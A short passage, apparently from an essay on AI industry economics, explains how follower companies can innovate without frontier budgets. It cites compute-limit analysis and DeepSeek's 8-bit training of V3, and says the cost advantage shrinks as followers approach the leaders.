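Followers can also do some of the exploration themselves. Barnett's analysis suggests that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically, which implies that many useful ideas can be developed without a frontier company's budget. DeepSeek, for example, worked out how to train V3 in an 8-bit format with only about two thousand chips.

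The savings should shrink as a follower catches up. Leading companies now publish less about their methods, and a follower that copies a model's outputs learns little about the failed experiments behind it. A company that wants to overtake the leaders has nobody to copy and must pay for its own experiments.
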